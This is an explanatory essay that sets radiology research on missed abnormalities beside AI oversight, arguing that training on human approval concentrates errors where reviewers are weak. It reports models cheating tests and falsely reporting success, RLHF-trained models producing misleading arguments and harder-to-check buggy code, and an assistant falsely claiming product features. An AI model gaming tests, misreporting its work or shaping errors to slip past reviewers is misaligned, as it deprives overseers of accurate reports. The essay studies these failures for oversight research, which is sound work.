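# What medical image reading research reveals about humans catching errors selected to evade detection

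## How medical images are read and how misses are counted

Medical image reading is the inspection of X-rays, scans and similar images of the body for signs of disease. Radiologists, physicians who specialise in imaging, do most of it. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an estimate of one billion examinations a year worldwide. A reader is anyone who interprets such an image. Readers sometimes fail to report an abnormality in the image, often one that a layperson can see once it is pointed out. Researchers have been able to measure these failures since the 1940s because the images are kept. Brady observes that almost all of a radiologist's decisions can be reviewed years later, which is true of few other medical specialties.

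These measurements also matter to people who work on AI, because many AI systems learn from human checking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Raters mark down only the mistakes they notice, so the errors that remain after training may be largely the ones that people are bad at catching. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided, for instance by giving the human reviewer a second AI system that criticises the first. Whether either approach works depends on what trained people overlook, and on how much of it is caught by a second look, another person or a machine's advice. Radiology researchers have measured all of these, but it is unclear how far their results apply to AI, because an AI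 system's errors may develop under something close to pressure to get past reviewers, which tumours do not.

### From the image to the recall decision

The process is easiest to study in breast cancer screening, because a programme invites healthy women on a fixed schedule and can trace what happens to them afterwards. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) describe how two trials within the Norwegian programme handled the images. Two radiologists read each examination independently and scored each breast from 1 to 5: 1 for negative, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant and 5 for high suspicion. If either radiologist gave a score of 2 or more, the case went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. A recalled woman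 has further imaging and, if the findings still look suspicious, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue. Women who are not recalled learn that their screen was normal.

Women who are recalled find out within weeks whether they have cancer. Nobody tests the rest, and Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a missed patient may leave the clinic without anyone ever learning of the error. The programme can only wait for later diagnoses. Some of these women develop an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) found that most programmes with a two-year interval report between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, and that these make up roughly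 17 to 30% of all cancers among screened women. Other overlooked cancers are found only at the next screening round.

An interval cancer may have been missed at screening, or it may have grown afterwards. Radiologists therefore go back to the screening image and sort the case into one of four classes. In a true interval cancer, the screening image shows nothing. An occult cancer does not show even on the image taken at diagnosis. "Minimal signs" means that the screening image shows something subtle that would hardly have justified a recall. A cancer counts as missed only if it is visible on the screening image and the readers overlooked or misjudged it. When the Norwegian radiologist Tone Hovda reviewed 1,010 interval cancers in this way, 24% were classed as missed, 28% showed minimal signs, and 48% were true or occult.

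Much of radiology lacks even this delayed check. Surgery or autopsy settles only a minority of cases, so researchers usually let a panel of experts decide what an image contained. Yerushalmy (1947), *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, shows both the reason for this practice and its drawback. Five specialists read chest films of 1,256 people in a veterans' institution, looking for signs of tuberculosis. On the standard large film, one specialist marked 50 people as positive and another marked 100. With no independent test for who had such signs, Yerushalmy pooled the readings. Five readers on four kinds of film gave 20 readings per person, and the 62 people with 11 or more positive readings counted as positive cases.

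Yerushalmy acknowledged that the rule leaves out some real cases. One person had positive readings from four of the five specialists on the standard film but only nine of 20 in all, because none of the five saw anything on the paper version. Radiologists who went back to the films agreed that the case was positive. Pooling readings guards well against one reader's lapse but gives no protection against a lapse that most readers share. If four in five overlook a lesion, the film is recorded as normal and nobody is charged with a miss. Any count of misses that relies on expert agreement will leave out such cases.

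### The basic measures

The standard measures all come from a four-cell table. The counts below are invented, but their proportions follow findings on chest films from the 1950s.

| | Abnormal films | Normal films | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports an abnormality | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Reader reports nothing | 30 | 882 | 912 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 30 abnormal films that the reader passed as normal are misses, or false negatives. The 18 normal films that the reader reported are false alarms, or false positives. The catch rate is the share of abnormal films that the reader reports, here 70 of 100. Medicine calls it sensitivity, and Yerushalmy had already defined it in 1947 as the probability of a correct diagnosis in positive cases. Specificity is the matching figure for normal films: 882 of 900, or 98%. Prevalence is the share of all films that contain an abnormality,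 here 10%. (Psychologists also use the word sensitivity, but for something else, the reader's ability to tell the two sorts of film apart. "Catch rate" avoids the confusion.)

Two readers who are equally good at telling abnormal films from normal ones can produce quite different tables, because each also sets a criterion, the amount of evidence needed to report a film as abnormal. Someone who reports only near-certainties might catch 50 of the 100 abnormal films and raise four false alarms. The same person, told to report anything faintly suspicious, might catch 85 and raise 120. Which result is better depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with an unnecessary biopsy. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity), with one point for each criterion. A reader who changes criterion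 moves along the same curve, but only better discrimination between normal and abnormal films raises it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal film looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

A catch rate is therefore a poor measure of skill without a false alarm rate. Yerushalmy's two specialists, who reported 50 and 100 positives, may have differed mainly in how much evidence they needed to call an image positive, but we can't tell from the two totals alone.

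### How often readers miss

The best-known error rate in the field comes from Leo Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who began publishing on diagnostic error in 1949. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) gives the rate he found as 33% on films that contained an abnormality, judged against a group of experts' answers. In his own later summary, Garland reported that readers missed about 30% of positive chest films and wrongly reported 2% of negative ones. Colleagues did not welcome the work, and one professor of radiology hoped Garland would stop because it was bad for morale.

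Later measurements have mostly been similar. Brady's literature survey includes studies of barium enemas in which the average observer missed 30% of visible lesions, and a study of chest X-rays in which 19% of lung cancers were missed. For breast screening, Wolfe cites 20 to 30%, and the more recent *Why we still miss breast cancers* cites 10 to 30%. Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, argues in RSNA's *Human Error In Radiology* that a rate so stable through seven decades of new machines must be due to the people and not the technology. He may be right, but the rate is less stable than this suggests, since Waite and colleagues report figures from 13 to 90% in academic settings, depending on the experimental conditions and on what the researchers counted as an error.

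The error rate in ordinary practice is very different from these numbers. Brady puts it at 3 to 5% of examinations, and Waite and colleagues at about 4%. In a trial of Radpeer, a scheme in which radiologists score one another's earlier reports, the rate was between 3 and 3.5% across more than 20,000 examinations.

The well-known 30% and 3% figures differ mostly because they use different denominators. In the table above, the reader misses 30 films, which is 30% of the 100 abnormal films but 3% of all 1,000. Counting the 18 false alarms as well, the reader is wrong on 4.8% of all films.

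The arithmetic shows only that the two figures can agree. It assumes that one film in ten is abnormal. In a hospital where half the films were abnormal, a 30% miss rate would mean errors on at least 15% of all reads, far above any reported rate. Either the abnormalities in daily practice are easier to spot than those researchers collect for experiments, or the colleagues who check daily practice overlook many of the errors themselves, and probably both are true. *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) bears on the second possibility by comparing two rough estimates of diagnostic errors per American radiologist per year. Extrapolating from harms reported to Pennsylvania's patient safety authority gives about 19, while applying a 4% error rate to the national volume of imaging gives nearly 700. Bruno takes the difference as support for the view that the vast majority of errors either go undetected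 or do no harm. The comparison cannot separate undetected errors from harmless ones, so it does not show how many errors checking misses.

When cancer is as rare as it is in screening, the error rate per read is nearly useless. Wolfe gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If 35 of 10,000 women have cancer, a reader who misses 30% of the cancers misses ten or eleven, an error on about 0.1% of reads. A reader who passed every film without looking at it would miss all 35 and still be wrong on only 0.35% of reads. A low error rate for any checking process, medical or otherwise, therefore needs to be reported with the number of errors there were to find. Separately, people also seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

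### What hindsight does to the count

To sort interval cancers into missed and not missed, someone has to judge an old image, and their judgement shifts when they know that a cancer was later found. Brady describes hindsight bias as the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe, falsely, that they would have predicted it. For example, a radiologist who is told that a tumour appeared in the upper left of the breast might look there and pick out one smudge among fifty as suspicious.

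*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured how much the review method changed the share of interval cancers classed as missed in the Norwegian programme. Six radiologists with nine to 34 years of mammography experience reviewed the earlier images of 231 interval cancers, mixed with images of 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases. When they read individually and blinded, they classed 19.9% of the interval cancers as missed, compared with 35.9% when they read individually and knew the outcome. Working in pairs or as a group made little difference to either figure (23.4% for blinded pairs, 33.8% for informed consensus). The strictness of the definition had a much larger effect. When a miss required a score of "probably malignant" or worse, only three of the 231 cancers (1.3%) qualified.

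Radiologists in smaller studies also judged more cancers to have been missed when they knew about the later diagnosis. Houssami and Hunter describe an experiment by Ciatto and colleagues in which six radiologists read the same 100 screening images three times, two weeks apart. Twenty of the images came from women with interval cancers. The radiologists knew nothing about these cancers the first time, knew that the set included some the second time, and had the diagnostic images beside them the third time. The average share of interval cancers judged missed rose from 24% to 33% to 42%. The order was the same for everyone, so some of the rise could come from seeing the images again, and 20 cancers is a small sample. In a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, which Brady cites, radiologists found evidence of cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when blinded and on 75% when they knew the later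 findings.

Yet knowing the outcome does not always raise the count of misses. Moshina and colleagues had five outside radiologists examine 110 screening examinations from women whose cancer was found later, either between screens or at the next round. In the blinded stage, a cancer counted as missed if at least two of the five gave its site a score of 2 or more, and 37.3% met that definition. In the informed stage, the five had to agree that the finding at the cancer site was obvious, and the share fell to 16.4% because the stricter definition outweighed the effect of hindsight. The blinded figure is also weaker evidence of missed cancers than it appears, because two or more of the radiologists gave a score of at least 2 on 47.8% of examinations from women who remained free of cancer at the next screen. Radiologists reading a special set of old films expect to find something and lower their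 criterion, even when they are blinded to individual outcomes. Researchers have occasionally avoided this problem by slipping old films into the ordinary daily workload, but only in small numbers.

The blinded count can leave out real misses, so it should not be treated as the true one. It has the same weakness as Yerushalmy's majority rule. In one Italian study that Houssami and Hunter list, three expert radiologists read the earlier films of 130 interval cancers blind, and any cancer that none of them would have recalled was classed as a true interval cancer, meaning that the tumour was not visible. A visible tumour of a kind that radiologists regularly overlook would also fall into that class. Informed radiologists can find such a tumour because they know where to look, but they also mark smudges that no one could fairly have been expected to report. The 16-point difference between 19.9%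 and 35.9% in the Norwegian data must include some of each, and the study design gives no way to separate them.

Screening programmes have adopted partial remedies. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* two radiologists studied each screening image before they opened the diagnostic one. *Interval cancers and duty of candour* describes the British classification, which since 2017 has included a class for cancers "seen with hindsight". That class counts as satisfactory with learning points. In the studies Houssami and Hunter collected, 13.6 to 35% of interval cancers were classed as missed, and most studies reported 20 to 25%. Differences of a few percentage points between programmes probably reflect how misses were counted.

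### What an average catch rate leaves out

Even if all these difficulties were solved and a reader's catch rate really was 70%, that rate would apply only to the mix of abnormalities used to measure it.

Yerushalmy's data show that the miss rate depends on the case. Of the 62 positive cases, 21 had lesions so plain that all 20 readings were positive. For the other 41, the average chance that a reading would miss the lesion was 27.6%. The average over all 62 cases is about 18%, which describes neither group. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) examines a scheme for people who read breast screening images, and reports average catch rates of 82%, 86% and 93% on three sets of 120 difficult cases. Around 700 people read each set, too many for chance differences in who took part to explain an 11-point spread, so the cancers in one set were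 probably harder to detect than those in another. The rate can also vary within a single image. Bruno cites a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities each, in which readers found the first about 78% of the time and the second and third about 40% of the time.

The general relation is a weighted sum. If abnormalities come in several kinds, then

overall catch rate = the sum, over all kinds, of (that kind's share of the abnormalities × the catch rate on that kind).

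An overall detection rate of 70% thus puts very little limit on the rate for any one kind of abnormality. A reader could miss every abnormality of a kind that makes up 30% or less of the total, and still catch 70% overall by finding enough of the others.

A reader's average catch rate also changes with the mix of lesions. If 80 of 100 abnormal films show a kind of lesion that a reader catches 85% of the time, and the other 20 show a kind that the same reader catches 10% of the time, the reader finds 68 of the first kind and two of the second, or 70 in all. If the proportions are reversed, the same reader, with the same skill and criterion, finds 17 of the 20 easy lesions and eight of the 80 hard ones. The catch rate drops from 70% to 25%, and a test on the original mix would not have predicted the drop.

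## How training can concentrate errors where reviewers are weak

A reader's catch rate varies with the mix of abnormalities, which in a hospital depends on which diseases people have and who comes in for a scan. When an AI system is trained on human approval, the people who check its work help determine which errors it keeps making. If raters reliably mark down arithmetic slips but seldom look up citations, training will discourage arithmetic slips but do little about false citations, which may eventually make up most of the remaining errors. A selected error is one that is present because reviewers tend not to catch errors of its kind.

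### The argument

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that AI-written research will contain many such errors. They examine a plan to hand over research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) to AI agents. Each generation of agents would work with human researchers to judge whether the next generation is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues think this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent had tried to sabotage it.

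Their reasoning about optimisation pressure runs roughly as follows:

1. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed.
2. Training on human feedback makes a model's outputs look correct to human judges.
3. On these tasks, an output that looks correct to human judges may well be wrong.
4. The people who later review the outputs have much the same weaknesses as the people whose judgements shaped the training.
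5. The errors that remain will therefore be mostly ones that the later reviewers are unlikely to catch.

The claim by Bowkis and colleagues about flawed judgement concerns questions such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more capable one. It does not cover everything that is hard to define. People can reliably judge whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Their evidence that people judge research badly comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves were carried by a medium called the luminiferous aether. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, though not how often this happens. Experiment and new theory eventually led physicists to abandon the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment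 researchers can rely on the same process, because an over-optimistic assessment may come to light only after someone has released a dangerous system.

The argument is much weaker where success is easy to check, as with a proof that a computer can verify. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered this when choosing tasks for a study of automated alignment work. They picked failures that public benchmarks already measure and contrasted these with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

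RLHF, almost by definition, trains a model to produce outputs that look right to judges. It is less clear how far AI research differs from human research in this respect. Scientists also write to satisfy referees, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which referees noticed at most a third of the flaws planted in a paper. Published human research presumably contains errors selected to evade detection too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has undetected errors, but hold that AI research is optimised more strongly for approval. This is plausible, since training adjusts a model over thousands of judged outputs and a scientist hears from a handful of referees a year, but Bowkis and colleagues give no figure for the difference.

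Bowkis and colleagues leave partly implicit the premise that later reviewers will overlook the same things as the raters used in training. Training favours errors that get past a particular group of people with particular tools and time limits, and those errors threaten later review only to the extent that the later reviewers miss the same things. If raters spend three minutes on each answer and later reviewers spend a week, an error that got past the raters may be obvious to the reviewers.

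Bowkis and colleagues argue all this but do not measure it. They do cite findings that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, so we can learn little from these figures about errors that nobody has noticed. One of their suggestions for future work is an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them. This would measure how often people catch errors hidden on purpose, which may differ from those that training leaves behind.

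They also expect what they call alien mistakes, which are hard to spot because they do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Alien mistakes can arise without optimisation pressure, even in a system that has never received human feedback. Reviewers could learn to look for them once someone had pointed them out. That may work less well for selected errors, because if reviewers' better checking feeds back into training, training will favour the errors they still miss. The two problems can also combine, because feedback from raters will not discourage an alien mistake they overlook.

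Bowkis and colleagues give three further reasons to expect trouble. Agents may produce more work than people have time to check carefully, agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, and some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow. An assessment can go wrong even when every result is sound. Ten papers may each offer good evidence that a model is not scheming, but if all ten rest on one unrecognised assumption, anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

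### What a review leaves behind

Some of the argument is arithmetic, and it applies to any imperfect check. Let p_i be the share of all errors that belong to type i, and let c_i be the catch rate on that type. After one review, the number of surviving errors of type i is proportional to

p_i(1 − c_i).

Types with a low catch rate therefore make up a larger share of the errors after the review than before it.

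Suppose that a body of work contains 100 errors. Eighty are easy, and a reviewer catches each with a probability of 90%. The other 20 are hard, and the probability is 20%. Several equally skilled reviewers then check the work in turn, and each has the same chance with any given error as the one before. On average, the numbers develop like this:

| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left | Share that the next review catches |
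|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 80 | 20 | 100 | 76% |
| After one review | 8 | 16 | 24 | 43% |
| After two reviews | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 24% |
| After three reviews | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 21% |

The first review catches 76 of the 100 errors. The next reviewer is just as good but catches only 43% of the remaining 24, because 16 of them are hard. After three reviews, about ten errors remain, nearly all of them hard, and a fourth equally good reviewer would catch only about 21% of them. Someone who assumed that all three reviewers would catch 76% of the errors they saw would have expected only 1.4 to remain.

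The more the errors differ in how easy they are to catch, the further the catch rate drops. If C is the average catch rate at the first review and V is the variance of the catch rate across the errors, an equally skilled second review catches a share of C − V/(1 − C) of the remaining errors. In the example, C is 0.76 and V is 0.078, which gives 0.43. If every error were equally easy to catch, V would be zero and the second review would do as well as the first. The example also makes the favorable assumption that each hard error has a fresh 20% chance of being caught at every review. If the same person overlooks some of the same errors every time, further reviews by that person achieve even less.

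Catch rates in real checking can be about this unequal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how many planted errors AI systems found in scientific papers. On astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Code, working in a structured format, caught 91% of numerical errors, for which it wrote and ran its own checks. It caught 71% of mathematical errors, 56% of general errors and 27% of citation errors. If the four kinds were equally common, citation errors would make up almost half of the errors left after one review. A second review with the same catch rates would find 47% of the remaining errors, compared with 61% in the first. The weak spots also depended on the subject. The same system caught 60% of citation errors in machine learning papers.

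Some errors may escape every available check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where the altered paper lacked information that the original had contained. If a type of review never catches a certain type of error, repeating that review will not remove any of those errors.

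### Fewer errors or different errors

The reviews in the example only remove errors. The first review raises the share of hard errors from 20% to 67%, but their number falls from 20 to 16, so whoever uses the work is better off. Training may not reduce the number of hard errors, because it changes what the model produces next. A rater who overlooks an error rewards it as if it were a correct answer. Training can therefore raise the reward by replacing an error that raters catch with either a correct answer or an error that they miss.

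Before training, reviewers miss 24 of the same 100 errors. Suppose training eliminates all 80 easy errors. If the model now gets all 80 of those answers right, 20 hard errors remain, and reviewers miss 16. If it gets only 60 right and makes hard errors in the other 20, there are 40 hard errors, and reviewers catch eight and miss 32. In this second case, the total number of errors falls from 100 to 40 and the number reviewers find falls from 76 to eight, so the training looks to them like a great success. The break-even point is ten easy errors turning into hard ones, and beyond that, more errors get past the reviewers than before training.

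Training can replace an error that reviewers easily catch with either a correct answer or an error that is hard to catch. Every remaining error is hard to catch in both cases, so showing that training concentrates errors where reviewers are weak is not enough to show harm. The harm depends on how often training produces the hard error instead of the correct answer. That should depend on which is easier for the model to learn.

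Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, got both good and bad outcomes from one selection procedure that used an AI judge in place of human reviewers. A model wrote short Python programs in batches of eight. Each program received a score that combined visible tests with the judge's opinion, and the best two became the starting point for the next batch. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect the selection. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, but the winning programs also merged ranges that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

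On another task, 37 and 41 programs did so, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the remaining two tasks, the model wrote correct code throughout. The range errors appeared in the first batch, so the selection seems mostly to have preserved a mistake the model was already prone to make. The outcome also depended on the judge, which in those two runs could solve the task itself in only one attempt out of three. When a smaller model that solved it every time replaced that judge, only four of the run's 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and the run ended with correct programs.

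Selection can leave reviewers with the errors they are least able to catch, even if the AI system has no intention to deceive. A system that concealed its errors on purpose would have the same effect.

### A test with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned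 more for correct judgements. The researchers compared each model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without telling the evaluators which version had produced an output.

Asking people to rate every output during training would cost too much, so developers normally train against an automatic stand-in for human judgement. For the question task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, which are models that predict human ratings. They had trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other had learned from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two AI models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on simple tests and written 2.4 per program on average.

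After RLHF, evaluators approved of more outputs (by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points), but the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
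| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong output a false positive, which a radiologist would call a miss. The evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs, which is worse than guessing.

The figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the later version had not merely failed on harder questions. Evaluators also spent slightly more time on the later version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort. But the errors took a different form. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more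 convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read, with more complex control flow, and contained fewer of the out-of-bounds errors that evaluators tended to look for first.

On one problem, the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The program it wrote after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluators wrote. If this problem is typical, training did more than remove the errors evaluators catch, because the program with more failures also had errors that were harder to catch.

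Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and the truth rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

However, the question task is an extreme case of weak review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Even before RLHF, evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of outputs, compared with the half they would have gotten wrong by guessing.

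### The dispute over the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the result. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that on the question-answering task the model had little chance to learn anything else.

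The code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and estimated that 86 to 89% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

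They then ran a corrected version in which both models received the whole story. They replaced Llama 2, which could not handle such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to just over 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not become accurate, but the decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

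The corrected run covered only one of the three settings, the question task with the general reward model, and no people judged the outputs. It shows that a model with access to the story learns to answer better, but RLHF could make a model more accurate while also making its remaining errors harder to catch. A model that is right 70% of the time is still wrong on 30% of questions, and the run did not test how many of those wrong answers people would accept.

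Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training for the programming task, but they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models. A reward model without the story was meant to imitate real raters with little time, who cannot check a long text either. They added that widely used training software commonly shortens inputs, even if the largest laboratories can avoid it. They maintained that the deception was unintended, because they had not trained or prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception itself, but granted that intention is a matter of degree and that people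 may draw the line elsewhere.

This reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. A hurried rater may well skip the story, but a model that has received little of the story cannot earn its reward by answering questions about it correctly. Wen and colleagues' question task therefore shows the effect of training on approval when the model is largely unable to be accurate, and the size of that effect may be different in better-built systems.

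The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The model received most of the problem descriptions in full, and the reward imitated something the evaluators actually did. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). But the result is based on only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

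### Later experiments with people

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model as a shopping assistant with 200 people, each of whom had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. One version of the assistant was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and 64% of buyers regretted the purchase. A second version was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its rating was 3.69 before buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement and 3.71 afterward, and 23% of its buyers regretted the purchase.

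The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its users. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. This supports the idea that training on approval favours errors the rater does not notice, but with two reservations. First, the ratings used in training came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, so people judged the results but did not shape them. Second, the shoppers lacked the facts they needed to catch a false claim, however carefully they paid attention, whereas someone reading an X-ray can overlook a tumour that is visible on the screen.

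*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that satisfaction and misleading language both rose after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating. On a shopping benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became more common, including weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The study measured how often misleading language appeared, so it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers caught.

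*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined what makes people accept an AI system's answers, without training a model on the result. Participants judged whether answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. The experiment was small, with 25 people in each condition, but it identifies an effect that training on approval could exploit. A model can win more acceptance by changing the text around an answer without changing the answer.

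Reviewers could protect themselves by trusting AI-written work less, and a commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the Bowkis paper posted on the forum LessWrong, expects them to. The commenter argues that people will notice some bad work, realise there is more, and give AI-generated results less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then count for no more than thousands of human-written ones. The main problems would be weak evidence and wasted effort, and false confidence would be a smaller one.

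To discount by the right amount, though, people need to know how many errors remain, and the number they catch is a poor guide. In the example where training turned 20 easy errors into hard ones, the number of errors reviewers caught fell from 76 to eight, while the number they missed rose from 24 to 32. Reviewers who based their trust on the errors they caught would have become much more trusting even though they were missing more.

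People may also find it hard to act on distrust they already have. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed a series of claims with an AI assistant. Those with an unhelpful assistant recognised that it was often wrong, rating how often at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for a helpful one. It still persuaded them on the last claim 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance. An assistant that argues in conversation probably puts more pressure on people than a written report does, so reviewers of AI-written research may find it easier to act on their distrust.

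## Perceptual misses and cognitive misses

A radiologist who overlooks a tumour and one who mistakes it for an old scar may both report that the lungs are clear. Overlooking the tumour is a perceptual miss, while noticing it but misjudging it is a cognitive miss. Training on approval could favour either kind of error, since a rater who excuses a mistake rewards it as much as one who fails to see it. But anyone trying to catch such errors needs to know which kind they are dealing with, because looking harder does little to help a reader who has already seen the tumour and dismissed it.

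### What auditors count

Brady puts perceptual errors at 60 to 80% of all reading errors and cognitive errors at 20 to 40%. Touyz, MacKenzine and colleagues (2018) found similar proportions in *Prevalent diagnostic discrepancy patterns found in chest x-ray error cases*. They sorted 51 errors from regular meetings at a British hospital where radiologists review reports that turned out to be wrong. More than 60% of the errors were perceptual, 29% were cognitive and 8% were failures of communication.

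Kim and Mansfield, whose figures Brady reproduces, classified 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist reported one abnormality but not another. In 7%, the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a scan. Together these three groups made up 71% of the errors, compared with 9% for faulty reasoning, in which the radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause.

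### Where the eyes went

Auditors have to infer what happened from the report, but researchers can get more direct evidence by recording a reader's eye movements. The eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second, then jump to the next, and a camera can track them using reflected infrared light. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used this method in the 1970s. Radiologists searched chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses by how long the reader's gaze had stayed within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about three centimetres on a film 60 centimetres away.

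| Class | Gaze near the nodule | What presumably went wrong | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | None | The reader never looked there | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Under 600 milliseconds | The reader looked but did not pick the nodule out from its surroundings | About 25% |
| Decision error | Over 600 milliseconds | The reader picked it out but decided it was nothing to report | About 45% |

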